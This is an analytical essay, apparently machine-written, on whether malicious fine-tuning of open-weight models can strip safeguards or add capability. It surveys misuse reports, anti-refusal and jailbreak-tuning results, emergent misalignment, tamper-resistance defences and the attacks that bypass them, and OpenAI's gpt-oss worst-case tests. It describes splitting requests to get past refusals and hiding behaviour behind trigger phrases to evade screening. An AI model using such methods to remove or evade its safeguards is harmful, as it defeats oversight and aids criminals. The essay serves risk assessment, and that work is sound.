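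Researchers disagree about why narrow training can cause broader misbehaviour. Some think that models already contain something like a villainous character, which the narrow training strengthens. Others think the model learns the intention behind the examples, so that training on deliberately insecure code makes it harmful in general. A third group looks to the training process itself. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict which questions would later bring out bad answers, which suggests that the starting model strongly affects where the misbehaviour appears. None of the changes they tried to the training process taught the narrow task equally well while keeping the model clearly better behaved elsewhere.

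Other work makes the effect look less dependable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Schreiber and Goldstein, who tried to reproduce it in 12 open-weight models and found consistent misalignment in only two. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that narrow training did cause misalignment, but that small features of the data made a large difference. Differences in answer length accounted for most of the initial result in which a few good examples seemed to realign the models almost immediately. Once the experimenters evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

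Emergent misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the amount of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual score doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. A developer has good reason to test for emergent misalignment after fine-tuning but can't yet predict reliably when it will occur. The criminal in the example would have little use for it, because it makes an agent misbehave unpredictably.

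### How real offenders got their models

The most detailed public record of misuse is Anthropic's report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which range from espionage to dating scams. Most of the offenders used Claude without modifying it and put their effort into getting access and avoiding detection. A French-speaking activist attacked political organisations and media for a month using only stolen API keys, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. A producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. Others went through unofficial resellers, including one that passed off a different model as Claude.

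Once they had access, many offenders disguised what they wanted. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developing software to spy on people, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. A Yemeni group designing guided missiles also divided its work across sessions, so that no single session revealed the purpose.

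Two of the operations also ran models on their own computers. An engineer who used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service had the finished system run on local models, so banning the engineer's account didn't stop it. A Chinese military researcher connected targeting software to a model on an internal network. Anthropic doesn't say that either had retrained a model. Russian developers did train a model for attack drones, but it was an image classifier for telling friend from enemy.

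The report's clearest examples of language-model training are commercial. Anthropic accuses Chinese AI companies of training their own models on Claude's outputs without permission (distillation), and attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in making the accusation. Anthropic says they wanted better products rather than models for committing crimes, but warns that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a model trained this way.

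Other developers also describe offenders who use whatever models they can get. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says offenders were adding AI to their existing methods and increasingly seemed to use several models. The company's February 2026 report of the same title says they may switch models between stages of an operation. Google found that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as having its own independent model, actually ran on jailbroken commercial ones.

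Security companies that study criminal markets mostly agree. Rapid7 (2026) describes a trade in jailbreaks, repackaged commercial services and fine-tuned open-weight models, in which buyers with little money often default to free tools and stolen accounts. On criminal forums, ReliaQuest found more interest in manipulating mainstream models or using uncensored open-weight ones than in building dedicated criminal models. Flashpoint partly disagrees. Its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) says that in the first half of 2026 offenders were systematically developing their own malicious models or finding ways around the restrictions on commercial ones. The report doesn't separate the two activities, so it gives little idea of how common retraining is.

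Offenders who want a retrained model can also download one that someone else has made. ThreatDown (2026), another security company, counted 6,644 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that their publishers advertised as free of guardrails, with more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Researchers and hobbyists download these models too, and nobody knows how many of the downloads led to a crime. ThreatDown also found that some of the most active criminal tools run on models rented from mainstream providers.

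This record is thin, and it is biased against finding malicious fine-tuning. AI developers mainly see what happens on their own services. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but a criminal who downloads a model and retrains it at home doesn't need an account. Anthropic also chose the cases in its misuse report because they were especially notable or new, so they don't show how common each method is. Security companies look more widely, but they sell protection against the threats they describe and rarely publish enough evidence for others to check their claims. The record is good evidence that offenders can do serious harm without retraining a model, but it is weak evidence that few of them retrain one.

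### When it becomes the main danger

Malicious fine-tuning is most likely to be the main danger when three conditions hold. First, the base model must have no serious flaws, because an attacker who knew of one could exploit it directly. Second, many people must be able to retrain the model. If only a few employees can, the danger is betrayal or theft, and the developer can concentrate on vetting those people and protecting the parameters. Third, the attacker must have no access to a stronger model that would do the job without retraining.

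The last condition depends on refusals as well as capability. Suppose an attacker can either retrain an open-weight model until it never refuses or prompt a stronger closed one that still refuses a share r of requests. By the earlier formula, retraining gives better results if

c_open > (1 - r) × c_closed

Suppose, hypothetically, that the open-weight model can solve 50% of the attacker's tasks and the closed model 80%. If the closed model refuses nine requests in ten, as Claude did when the Iranian developer asked openly, it completes only 8% of the tasks, and retraining the open-weight model is the better choice. If disguising the requests reduces refusals to 20%, the closed model completes 64% and is the better choice. The two models complete the same share of tasks when the closed model refuses 37.5% of requests. The risk of being banned or leaving evidence with the developer is a further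 reason to choose the open-weight model.

Better safeguards on closed models should therefore make malicious fine-tuning more attractive. Anthropic describes an early version of this shift in biology. A platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude used another company's model for the requests Claude would refuse. Its developers didn't need to retrain a model, because a more permissive one was already available.

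## Can safeguards be trained away without weakening the model?

The comparison between a retrained open-weight model and a prompted closed one assumed that retraining removes a model's refusals and leaves its other abilities intact. If retraining also damages the model, the criminal in the example ends up with an agent that never refuses but works worse than the company's. How much ability the model loses depends on how the attacker trains it and on whether the developer has managed to build in any resistance to retraining.

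### From ten examples to an "evil twin"

In 2023, Qi and colleagues carried out the ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned earlier and also undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2 with a handful of examples. The examples didn't have to be harmful. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes a set of ten that gave the model a new, obedient identity. Each looked innocent by itself, but the retrained model would answer arbitrary harmful questions.

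A model that stops refusing may still give poor answers, so researchers at FAR.AI also graded the answers. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues retrained GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1, and tested them on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with a second model as judge. A refusal scores zero, and any other reply scores higher the more specific and convincing it is. Before retraining, the models refused almost every request and the highest score was 6%. Afterwards, all four rarely refused and scored above 80%.

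The method was jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply when a prompt uses one particular jailbreak. In the full study that followed, Murphy and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on plain harmful examples brought its score to about 0.35 on StrongREJECT's scale of 0 to 1, while variants of jailbreak-tuning brought it to 0.7 or more. They attacked five OpenAI models, three Google models and one Anthropic model, and concluded that anyone who releases a fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", which is equally capable and can be used for any malicious purpose.

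The evidence that jailbreak-tuned models remain equally capable is weaker than the evidence that they comply with harmful requests. The researchers tested four of the OpenAI models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Three scored about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before, and GPT-4.1 mini scored worse. A multiple-choice exam is also weak evidence of whether an agent can still carry out a long task.

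Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the claim more widely in *TamperBench*. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, with 40 settings for each attack on each model. They then picked the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Every model had at least one such result above 0.74 on StrongREJECT. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.86 and 0.93. An attacker who tries several settings can therefore remove a model's refusals while keeping its performance close to the original, at least on exam questions.

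### What the attacker can lose

A less careful attacker can badly weaken the model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on lost ability and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found similar damage in one retrained version of their R1 model. It refused only 1.7% of requests and scored over 93% on StrongREJECT, but when they read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and that the answers were much worse. A damaged model can still score highly because StrongREJECT gives credit for convincing answers even if they are wrong.

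The choice of training method matters too. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Token Buncher*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same harmful requests and the same two graphics chips. For supervised fine-tuning they tried three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. For reinforcement learning the grader was a small classifier that scored how harmful each reply looked. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent, were:

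| Training | Harmful replies (StrongREJECT) | School mathematics | MMLU-Pro | Weapons-related questions with openly malicious wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 89.4 | 57.2 | 15.0 |
| Supervised, low learning rate | 30.0 | 87.6 | 57.1 | 30.4 |
| Supervised, medium | 65.5 | 33.2 | 49.6 | 52.1 |
| Supervised, high | 68.1 | 49.4 | 45.8 | 11.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.6 | 89.2 | 57.1 | 65.3 |

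Supervised fine-tuning either left many refusals in place or damaged the model's other skills. Reinforcement learning removed more refusals with almost no damage to those skills, and on the two other models in the study it lowered ordinary test scores by at most 2.2 points. This is probably because the supervised model learned to imitate someone else's answers, including their style and mistakes, while the model trained with reinforcement learning only shifted between answers it could already give. The attack took about 50 minutes, which would cost less than $4 at the rate of $2 per chip-hour used earlier.

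The rise from 15% to 65% in the last column mostly reflects fewer refusals rather than greater dangerous skill. The training data contained only requests and a score for how harmful each reply looked, so it gave the model no facts to learn. The model must already have been able to answer most of the requests it refused. Reinforcement learning lowered the refusal rate and left the underlying skill roughly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning at the higher learning rates lowered both.

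All of these tests use single questions. *AgentHarm*, a 2024 benchmark by Andriushchenko and colleagues, instead has 110 malicious tasks that an agent must carry out in several steps with tools. *AgentHarm* found that a simple jailbreak prompt made leading models of the time comply, and that the agents largely kept the skill they showed on harmless versions of the tasks. This seems to conflict with the studies in which jailbreaks made answers worse, but the type of jailbreak may explain the difference. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues note that one of the strongest jailbreaks rewrites the request, sometimes making it much vaguer, and another bans words that a good answer would often need. A jailbreak that leaves the request unchanged should be less likely to make the answer worse.

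Anti-refusal training can therefore give an attacker a model as capable as the original, but these experiments provide no evidence that it can produce a more capable one. The attacker would need capability training to do that.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the base

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still contains the knowledge it was trained not to share. Developers could avoid this by never teaching the model that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology relevant to weapons. They listed technical terms and flagged every training document that contained at least two of them. In the stricter version of the filter, they discarded everything flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the other version, they used a small language model to check some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering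 took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

Researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove dangerous biology, then attacked them by fine-tuning on 24,453 documents about the removed topics. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier defences, which developers apply after pretraining, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on subjects other than biology, but the filter also removed many harmless biology documents. Filtering would most disadvantage people who do legitimate work on the removed topics.

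The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which costs only $68 at $2 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to cost more. Building the benchmark they used, with its documents and test questions, cost more than $200,000, and they think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. That is a serious obstacle for a lone criminal but a minor one for a government. An attacker can also get around the filter by putting the missing information in the prompt. In the experiments, the filtered models could use a passage that contained the answer. This is of limited help to an attacker, because someone who can find the right passage could also read it.

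Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual words and phrases from training data instead of whole documents. They used ordinary medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Filtering words and phrases slightly lowered scores in biology, the neighbouring subject, and had no visible effect on other subjects.

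The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how much fine-tuning an attacker needs to restore medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they added one that used some of those documents to make medical text less probable. In a model with about a billion parameters, filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens of medical fine-tuning, while filtering with the added steps lasted for 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. General ability barely changed, although biology suffered somewhat more than it did from filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from a factor of three at 113 million parameters.

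Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. It is also far below the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' work, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the tokens needed for the model to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer expert questions. A model can probably learn a field's vocabulary and style long before it can answer expert questions, so the smaller number may understate how much data an attacker would need to restore useful knowledge.

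Outsiders have already put some filtered knowledge back into a real model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work on Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers left certain viruses out of its training data. Fine-tuning it on the missing viral genomes improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Nobody knows how well the model would have performed without the filter, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning recovered.

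Filtering also doesn't suit every danger. According to Casper and colleagues, it works best when a developer removes a whole area of science or engineering. It has done little against toxic language or willingness to help with harm, which don't depend on specific facts. One version of filtering also had little effect in gpt-oss. They consider it an open question whether filtering suits hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. If a developer removed everything about software flaws from the base model in the example, the criminal's agent would be worse at breaking in and the company's agent worse at finding what to repair.

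### Making retraining fail

Other defences leave the knowledge in the model and try to make harmful retraining fail. One is tamper-resistant training. Its best-known version, TAR, repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the model so that it would still refuse afterwards. Gloaguen and colleagues used the same method for the opposite purpose, to plant their hidden misbehaviour.

TAR's resistance has come at a high price. Hossain and colleagues found that it lowered the worst harmfulness score on Llama-3-8B by 0.12. Even before any attack, however, the protected model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the ordinary one. Eight points of that difference came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, reached a similar verdict by another route. They fine-tuned 11 models on harmful data for 500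 steps, tested them every 100 steps, and multiplied safety by capability each time, so that

resistance at step t = safety(t) × capability(t)

A model that stays safe by becoming useless gets a low score under this rule. TAR kept its safety at 0.92 over the whole attack, but its capability averaged 0.14, below the 0.25 that random guessing gets on questions with four options, and it came last of the 11.

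Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, to three models each. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of the seven cut Llama's MMLU-Pro score to between 7% and 9% and still let most of the harmful behaviour return. Some did better against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After the experimenters tuned its settings, a defence called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could be useful in a fine-tuning service, where the developer can limit what customers do, but it won't stop someone who has downloaded the model and can train it for as long as they like.

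A self-destructing model is supposed to get worse at everything when someone retrains it for harm. SEAM, a defence of this kind, sets the model's parameters so that changes that improve harmful answers are roughly opposite to changes that improve harmless ones. An attacker who trains the model to help with crime should therefore also wreck its ordinary skills.

Feng and colleagues designed a defence against harmful reinforcement learning, which keeps more of a model's ability than supervised training does. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce when all attempts score alike, so their defence, TokenBuncher, makes the model nearly certain of its reply to a harmful request. The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If p is the probability of each possible next token,

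H = -Σ p log p

Feng and colleagues prove that the push from a training step can't exceed a constant times the square root of the average entropy. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, the entropy is 0.056, and the largest possible push is about three and a half times smaller. The defence also adds random noise to the unlikely tokens, so that an attacker who does stop the model from refusing gets gibberish.

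In tests on three models, TokenBuncher cut the share of harmful replies after an attack by 52%, compared with 3% and 10% for two older defences. Models protected by it also scored lower on the maliciously worded weapons questions after the attack than before it, and it reduced performance for ordinary users by only 0.3%. These are the best results of any defence in this group, but they come from TokenBuncher's inventors, and it addresses only one kind of training. Feng and colleagues combine it with SEAM or a similar defence to counter attackers who start with supervised examples.

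An attacker may not need to train the model at all. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two simple methods on models protected by SEAM or TAR. One edits the parameters directly to suppress refusals, and the other interferes with the start of the model's reply. Before the attack, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model protected by SEAM gave harmful answers to at most 2% of requests in three sets. After the direct edit, it answered between 73% and 96%. With TAR, the range was lower, at 26% to 62%, but TAR had already removed much of the model's ability. These figures somewhat overstate the success of a single attack, because the researchers made up to 96 differently edited copies and counted a request as answered if any copy answered it. With a single edit chosen in advance, the SEAM model still answered 58% and 84% of requests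 in two of the sets, but only 8% in the third.

The self-destruct mechanism did not trigger because nobody retrained the model. Kuo and colleagues conclude more generally that a model will remain vulnerable if it retains harmful knowledge and only refuses to output it. Their additional defence against direct edits lowered attack success rates by only 10% to 20%.

### Screening in fine-tuning services

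Developers who keep a model on their own servers can inspect each training job. Murphy and colleagues got past the checks of OpenAI and Amazon. In their earlier report, they complained that companies were barely trying, since a simple filter on the finished model's replies would have stopped their attacks. A customer can get around simple checks by hiding the harmful behaviour behind a code or trigger phrase, so that the training data and the finished model look harmless to anyone who doesn't know it.

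Egler and colleagues tested a more thorough inspector, Claude Sonnet 4, which had the training data, the model before and after fine-tuning, and tools for questioning and testing both. It could read the data, work out any code it was written in, and send the fine-tuned model a harmful request in that code. They ran it 20 times on each of eight malicious jobs that had passed OpenAI's existing checks and five harmless ones. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of the inspections of harmless jobs, it flagged 56% of the inspections of malicious ones. Reading the training data alone caught 23%.

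Because most customers are honest, even a false-alarm rate of 1% can mean that most flags are wrong. Suppose a service handles 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are malicious. The inspector would catch about 56 of those and also flag about 1,000 jobs from honest customers, so only one flag in 19 would be right. A company could use the inspector to decide which jobs a person should examine, but it couldn't reasonably ban every customer flagged. Some of the false alarms occurred because harmless training had accidentally weakened a model's refusals, and the inspector detected the change.

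Screening reduces the number of malicious copies that get through, but it doesn't make those copies any less capable. Like other safeguards on closed models, it may also push attackers towards open-weight models.

### What a working defence would do to parity

If tamper resistance or self-destruction worked as intended, the criminal would have to choose between an agent that refuses harmful requests and one that no longer works. The company doesn't need to retrain its agent for harm, so it would end up with the better agent even though both had downloaded the same file. This advantage could shrink if the company trains its agent for security work, because a defence that reacts to training on attack techniques might also react to that training.

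Filtering a base model's training data weakens every agent built on it. A vaccine laboratory and a terrorist who download a filtered model both get one that knows little about dangerous viruses, and whoever pays to restore that knowledge first gains an advantage. For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could favour legitimate users by giving only trusted customers access to a database of the missing material, because a filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt.

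Either kind of defence helps only if the attacker can't download an equally good model without it. Earlier releases stay available, and a criminal needs only one undefended model. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against malicious fine-tuning before release. For the others, no developer has published an estimate of how much ability, if any, the model would lose if an attacker trained its safeguards away.

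## Can malicious fine-tuning make an agent more capable than others on its base?

The criminal's agent can overtake the company's only if capability training teaches it something the company's agent hasn't learned. In August 2025, OpenAI tried this kind of training on its own model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it for anyone to download.

Wallace and colleagues took the role of the skilled attacker described earlier, with a seven-figure computing budget. They used the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models, so few real attackers would have had better tools. Because gpt-oss had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, they expected further training to improve it in particular fields but not to make it much more capable overall.

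### Biology

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on a difficult science exam. They then trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser. Some questions came from public and in-house collections, and others from laboratory procedures into which o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted errors. They added the faulty procedures because, in early experiments, the model had trailed human experts most at finding such errors.

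They compared the result with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse and with three open-weight models that they had not retrained. On OpenAI's four internal tests, it did as follows:

| Test | Task | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
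| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why an experiment with an unpublished procedure failed | Worse | Clearly better, as was the original gpt-oss |

On the first test, human experts score about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored higher than the experts. On ProtocolQA, where a strong expert scores 54%, the fine-tuned model still scored lower, even after training on similar material. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model about matched o3 on them and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

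It is less clear how much of the improvement came from new skill. Wallace and colleagues first credit the biology results to both the end of refusals and greater ability in biology, but later attribute most of the improvement to the end of refusals and the browsing tool. Only the first test had provoked many refusals, so browsing and skill must explain most of any gain on the other three. A company with the same base model could also remove refusals and add a browser. The only gain it would find hard to match is the one from specialised training data, and only if it couldn't get similar data.

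OpenAI had also tried to limit the base model's knowledge by filtering out hazardous material and cutting several biology datasets by about half before pretraining. To test whether the cut had reduced capabilities that an attacker could restore, the researchers gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without the cut. The two models did about equally well, both in general and in biology, so restoring the missing half would probably help an attacker little. Wallace and colleagues list restoring the filtered material as one way an attacker might get further than they did, and the comparison doesn't show whether it would help.

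### Cybersecurity

For hacking, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 challenges, some from high-school and university competitions and some of unknown difficulty, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The agent had a command line, security tools and a browser that blocked websites with solutions.

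The model's score on professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. The researchers also tested it on five simulated computer networks, four of which they rated easy, where an agent has to carry out a sequence of steps. No model, including o3, completed any of these without hints. On every test, o3 equalled or beat every version of gpt-oss. Three other approaches, including supervised training on a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four percentage points.

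Most of what had helped in biology couldn't help with the security exercises. The original gpt-oss never refused them, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. Browsing was also little use. The agent didn't try it in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%.

Wallace and colleagues blame most of the remaining failures on the model's general weakness as an agent. It started commands that ran past the time limit, misused its tools, overlooked hints and gave up on promising approaches too early. Such mistakes do more damage on longer tasks. If an attack takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the attack in 12% of attempts. At 80% per step, the figure is 1%. Knowing more about security doesn't help much when an agent fails for other reasons, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in general agent work.

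An attacker could instead try again and again. The researchers fitted a curve to their results on the professional challenges and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each to solve 75% of them. They used a version of the pass@k formula that allows for repeated mistakes:

pass@k = 1 - (1 - p)^(k^α)

If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A smaller α means that later attempts tend to fail for the same reasons as earlier ones. With an α of 0.5, 367 attempts would be equivalent to only about 19 independent ones. An attacker who searches public code for flaws on a private computer could make hundreds of attempts. On someone else's live system, that many would probably get the attacker detected.

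### How hard did OpenAI try?

A failed attempt to make a model more dangerous is reassuring only if the attempt was skilled and thorough. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and patchy. It covered code-breaking exercises well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their scaffolds were simple, and other researchers had obtained better results by letting an agent delegate work to sub-agents. They also did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make those models.

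In October 2025 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of the method. It had seen an early draft, descriptions of the training data and records of tests on o4-mini, which OpenAI had used for its first experiments. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days.

OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's table lists eight, probably because METR considered one urgent recommendation only partly addressed. OpenAI accepted five of the seven suggestions for improving the model's performance, but only two of the six for further tests. The review led to substantive changes. For instance, OpenAI added the faulty laboratory procedures after METR asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA. An early version of ProtocolQA had also overestimated the models,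 so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model.

In the unresolved recommendation, METR asked which scores would put a model at the "High" capability level in OpenAI's safety policy. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI replied that it had registered thresholds internally in advance, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can check that the fine-tuned model scored below o3, but not how close either model came to that level. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and, at OpenAI's request, removed one passage about an earlier draft.

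METR also pointed to a case outside the review's scope. A biology company with more money than the assumed attacker might retrain the model heavily for legitimate work and publish the result. A criminal could then download that version, with most of the expensive training already done. The company in the running example could download it too, so everyone who used the new version would share the advantage.

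### Marginal and absolute risk

Wallace and colleagues measured both absolute risk, which is how dangerous a model is by itself, and marginal risk, which is the danger its release adds to what people can already do with other available models. A model that is slightly better than one already available adds little marginal risk, even if both could help someone cause a disaster. OpenAI judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small because other open-weight models scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. In the paper's 2026 conference version, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the net new harm from the release was limited.

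They also warned against relying on marginal risk alone. If each of 15 successive releases were 5% more capable than the best model before it, every developer could correctly report that its own model had added little. But the last model would be about twice as capable as the one everybody had at the start.

Neither marginal risk nor absolute risk directly compares agents on the same base. A criminal's retrained copy of gpt-oss could be better than the company's copy and still add no marginal risk, because some other downloadable model was already as good. Even a retrained copy that was no better than the company's could pose a high absolute risk.

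### The same question a year later

The comparison with o3 was reassuring in 2025 because o3 was below OpenAI's High level. It is much less reassuring now because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that a new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

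Open-weight models have improved as well. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They had Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot AI, attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to get through. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for such work in June, reached step 11. The best American closed models averaged 28.5 steps.

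One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. The network also had no defenders and had a path deliberately left for the attacker. Kimi K3 did worse at turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. It did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of 41 cases, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average.

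The assessment reports no fine-tuning, so an attacker who downloaded Kimi K3 could get at least this much capability from it. OpenAI's researchers had failed to get gpt-oss through a single easy network, even with specialised training. The networks were different, so the results aren't exactly comparable, but a year of general progress seems to have helped attackers far more than malicious fine-tuning did.

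The effect of malicious fine-tuning on a newer model like Kimi K3 is harder to predict. If poor time management and clumsy tool use limited gpt-oss, security training may help more in a model that has mostly overcome those problems. Alternatively, newer models may have learned so much about security before release that further training would add little.

OpenAI's products are weak evidence for the first possibility. In November 2026 it introduced a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as a major leap in security research. That description comes from a product announcement, and OpenAI probably has much better training data than a criminal would. Still, OpenAI would have had little reason to build the model if specialised training no longer made any difference.

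### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

Hubinger suggested in the exchange described earlier that fine-tuning a sufficiently general model only locates abilities it already has. Researchers have since tested a version of this claim for reinforcement learning by giving the base model many attempts at each problem and checking whether it eventually solves everything the trained model solves. If it does, training has only made the model more reliable.

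Yue and colleagues made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) across several model families, sizes and training methods. They concluded that the base model could already produce every line of reasoning that the trained model used. Training also removed some solutions, so the base model could solve certain problems that the trained model couldn't.

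A hypothetical example shows how a model that is worse on a single attempt can solve more problems when given many. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises its success rate on A to 60% but eliminates the approach that sometimes worked on B. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 30% across the two problems and the base model 3.5%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

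Researchers at Nvidia disputed how general this result was. In ProRL, a 2025 study, they trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks than usual. They reported that it could then solve some problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it was given. In their view, short training runs on mathematics and code had made reinforcement learning look more limited than it is.

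*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) accepts much of the original finding and proposes a way around it. The method first samples many attempts to find problems at the edge of what the base model can solve. A teacher then gives guidance on those problems and slightly harder ones, and reinforcement learning makes the new ways of reasoning reliable. This improved results for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, whether they had one attempt or 256.

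This result and the one from Yue and colleagues can both be right because this one involved a teacher. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't build on a task the model never solves, so the first successes have to come from outside, or training has to continue until the model finds them by chance. An attacker who wants abilities beyond the base therefore needs expert examples, a stronger model that will help, or a long and expensive training run. The company can use the same sources, and a stronger model would probably teach an agent to repair software more readily than to break into it.

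Some of the hidden ability that this measure seems to show in a base model may be luck. If a problem has 100 possible answers, a model that guesses at random has a 92% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. Luck is less likely to explain success at a long hacking task, where guessing one answer isn't enough.

The dispute matters less than it may seem to for two owners of the same base model. Greater reliability helps a thief a great deal if a failed attempt sets off an alarm, even if it adds no new ability. If failures have no consequences, the owner of a copy without the fine-tuning can largely make up for lower reliability by trying more times.

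### A 40% gain for less than $36

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger improvement in hacking than OpenAI obtained. The researchers, mostly from Princeton University, gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on one advanced graphics chip, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker could use no outside data and no stronger model. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight programming model, and its performance on 36 exercises from a high-school hacking competition rose by more than 40%.

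The agent succeeded 58% of the time on a single attempt, so a 40% gain means reaching at least 81%. But the higher figure is the chance of at least one success in several attempts, so the gain is not an improvement in the agent's skill on each attempt. If the agent had the same 58% chance on every exercise and the attempts were independent, a second try alone would bring it to 82%. Repetition helps less than this in practice because real exercises vary in difficulty.

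The researchers compared five ways of spending the money. Having the model revise its own prompt after each failure worked better than fine-tuning, and allowing more attempts or more steps also helped a good deal.

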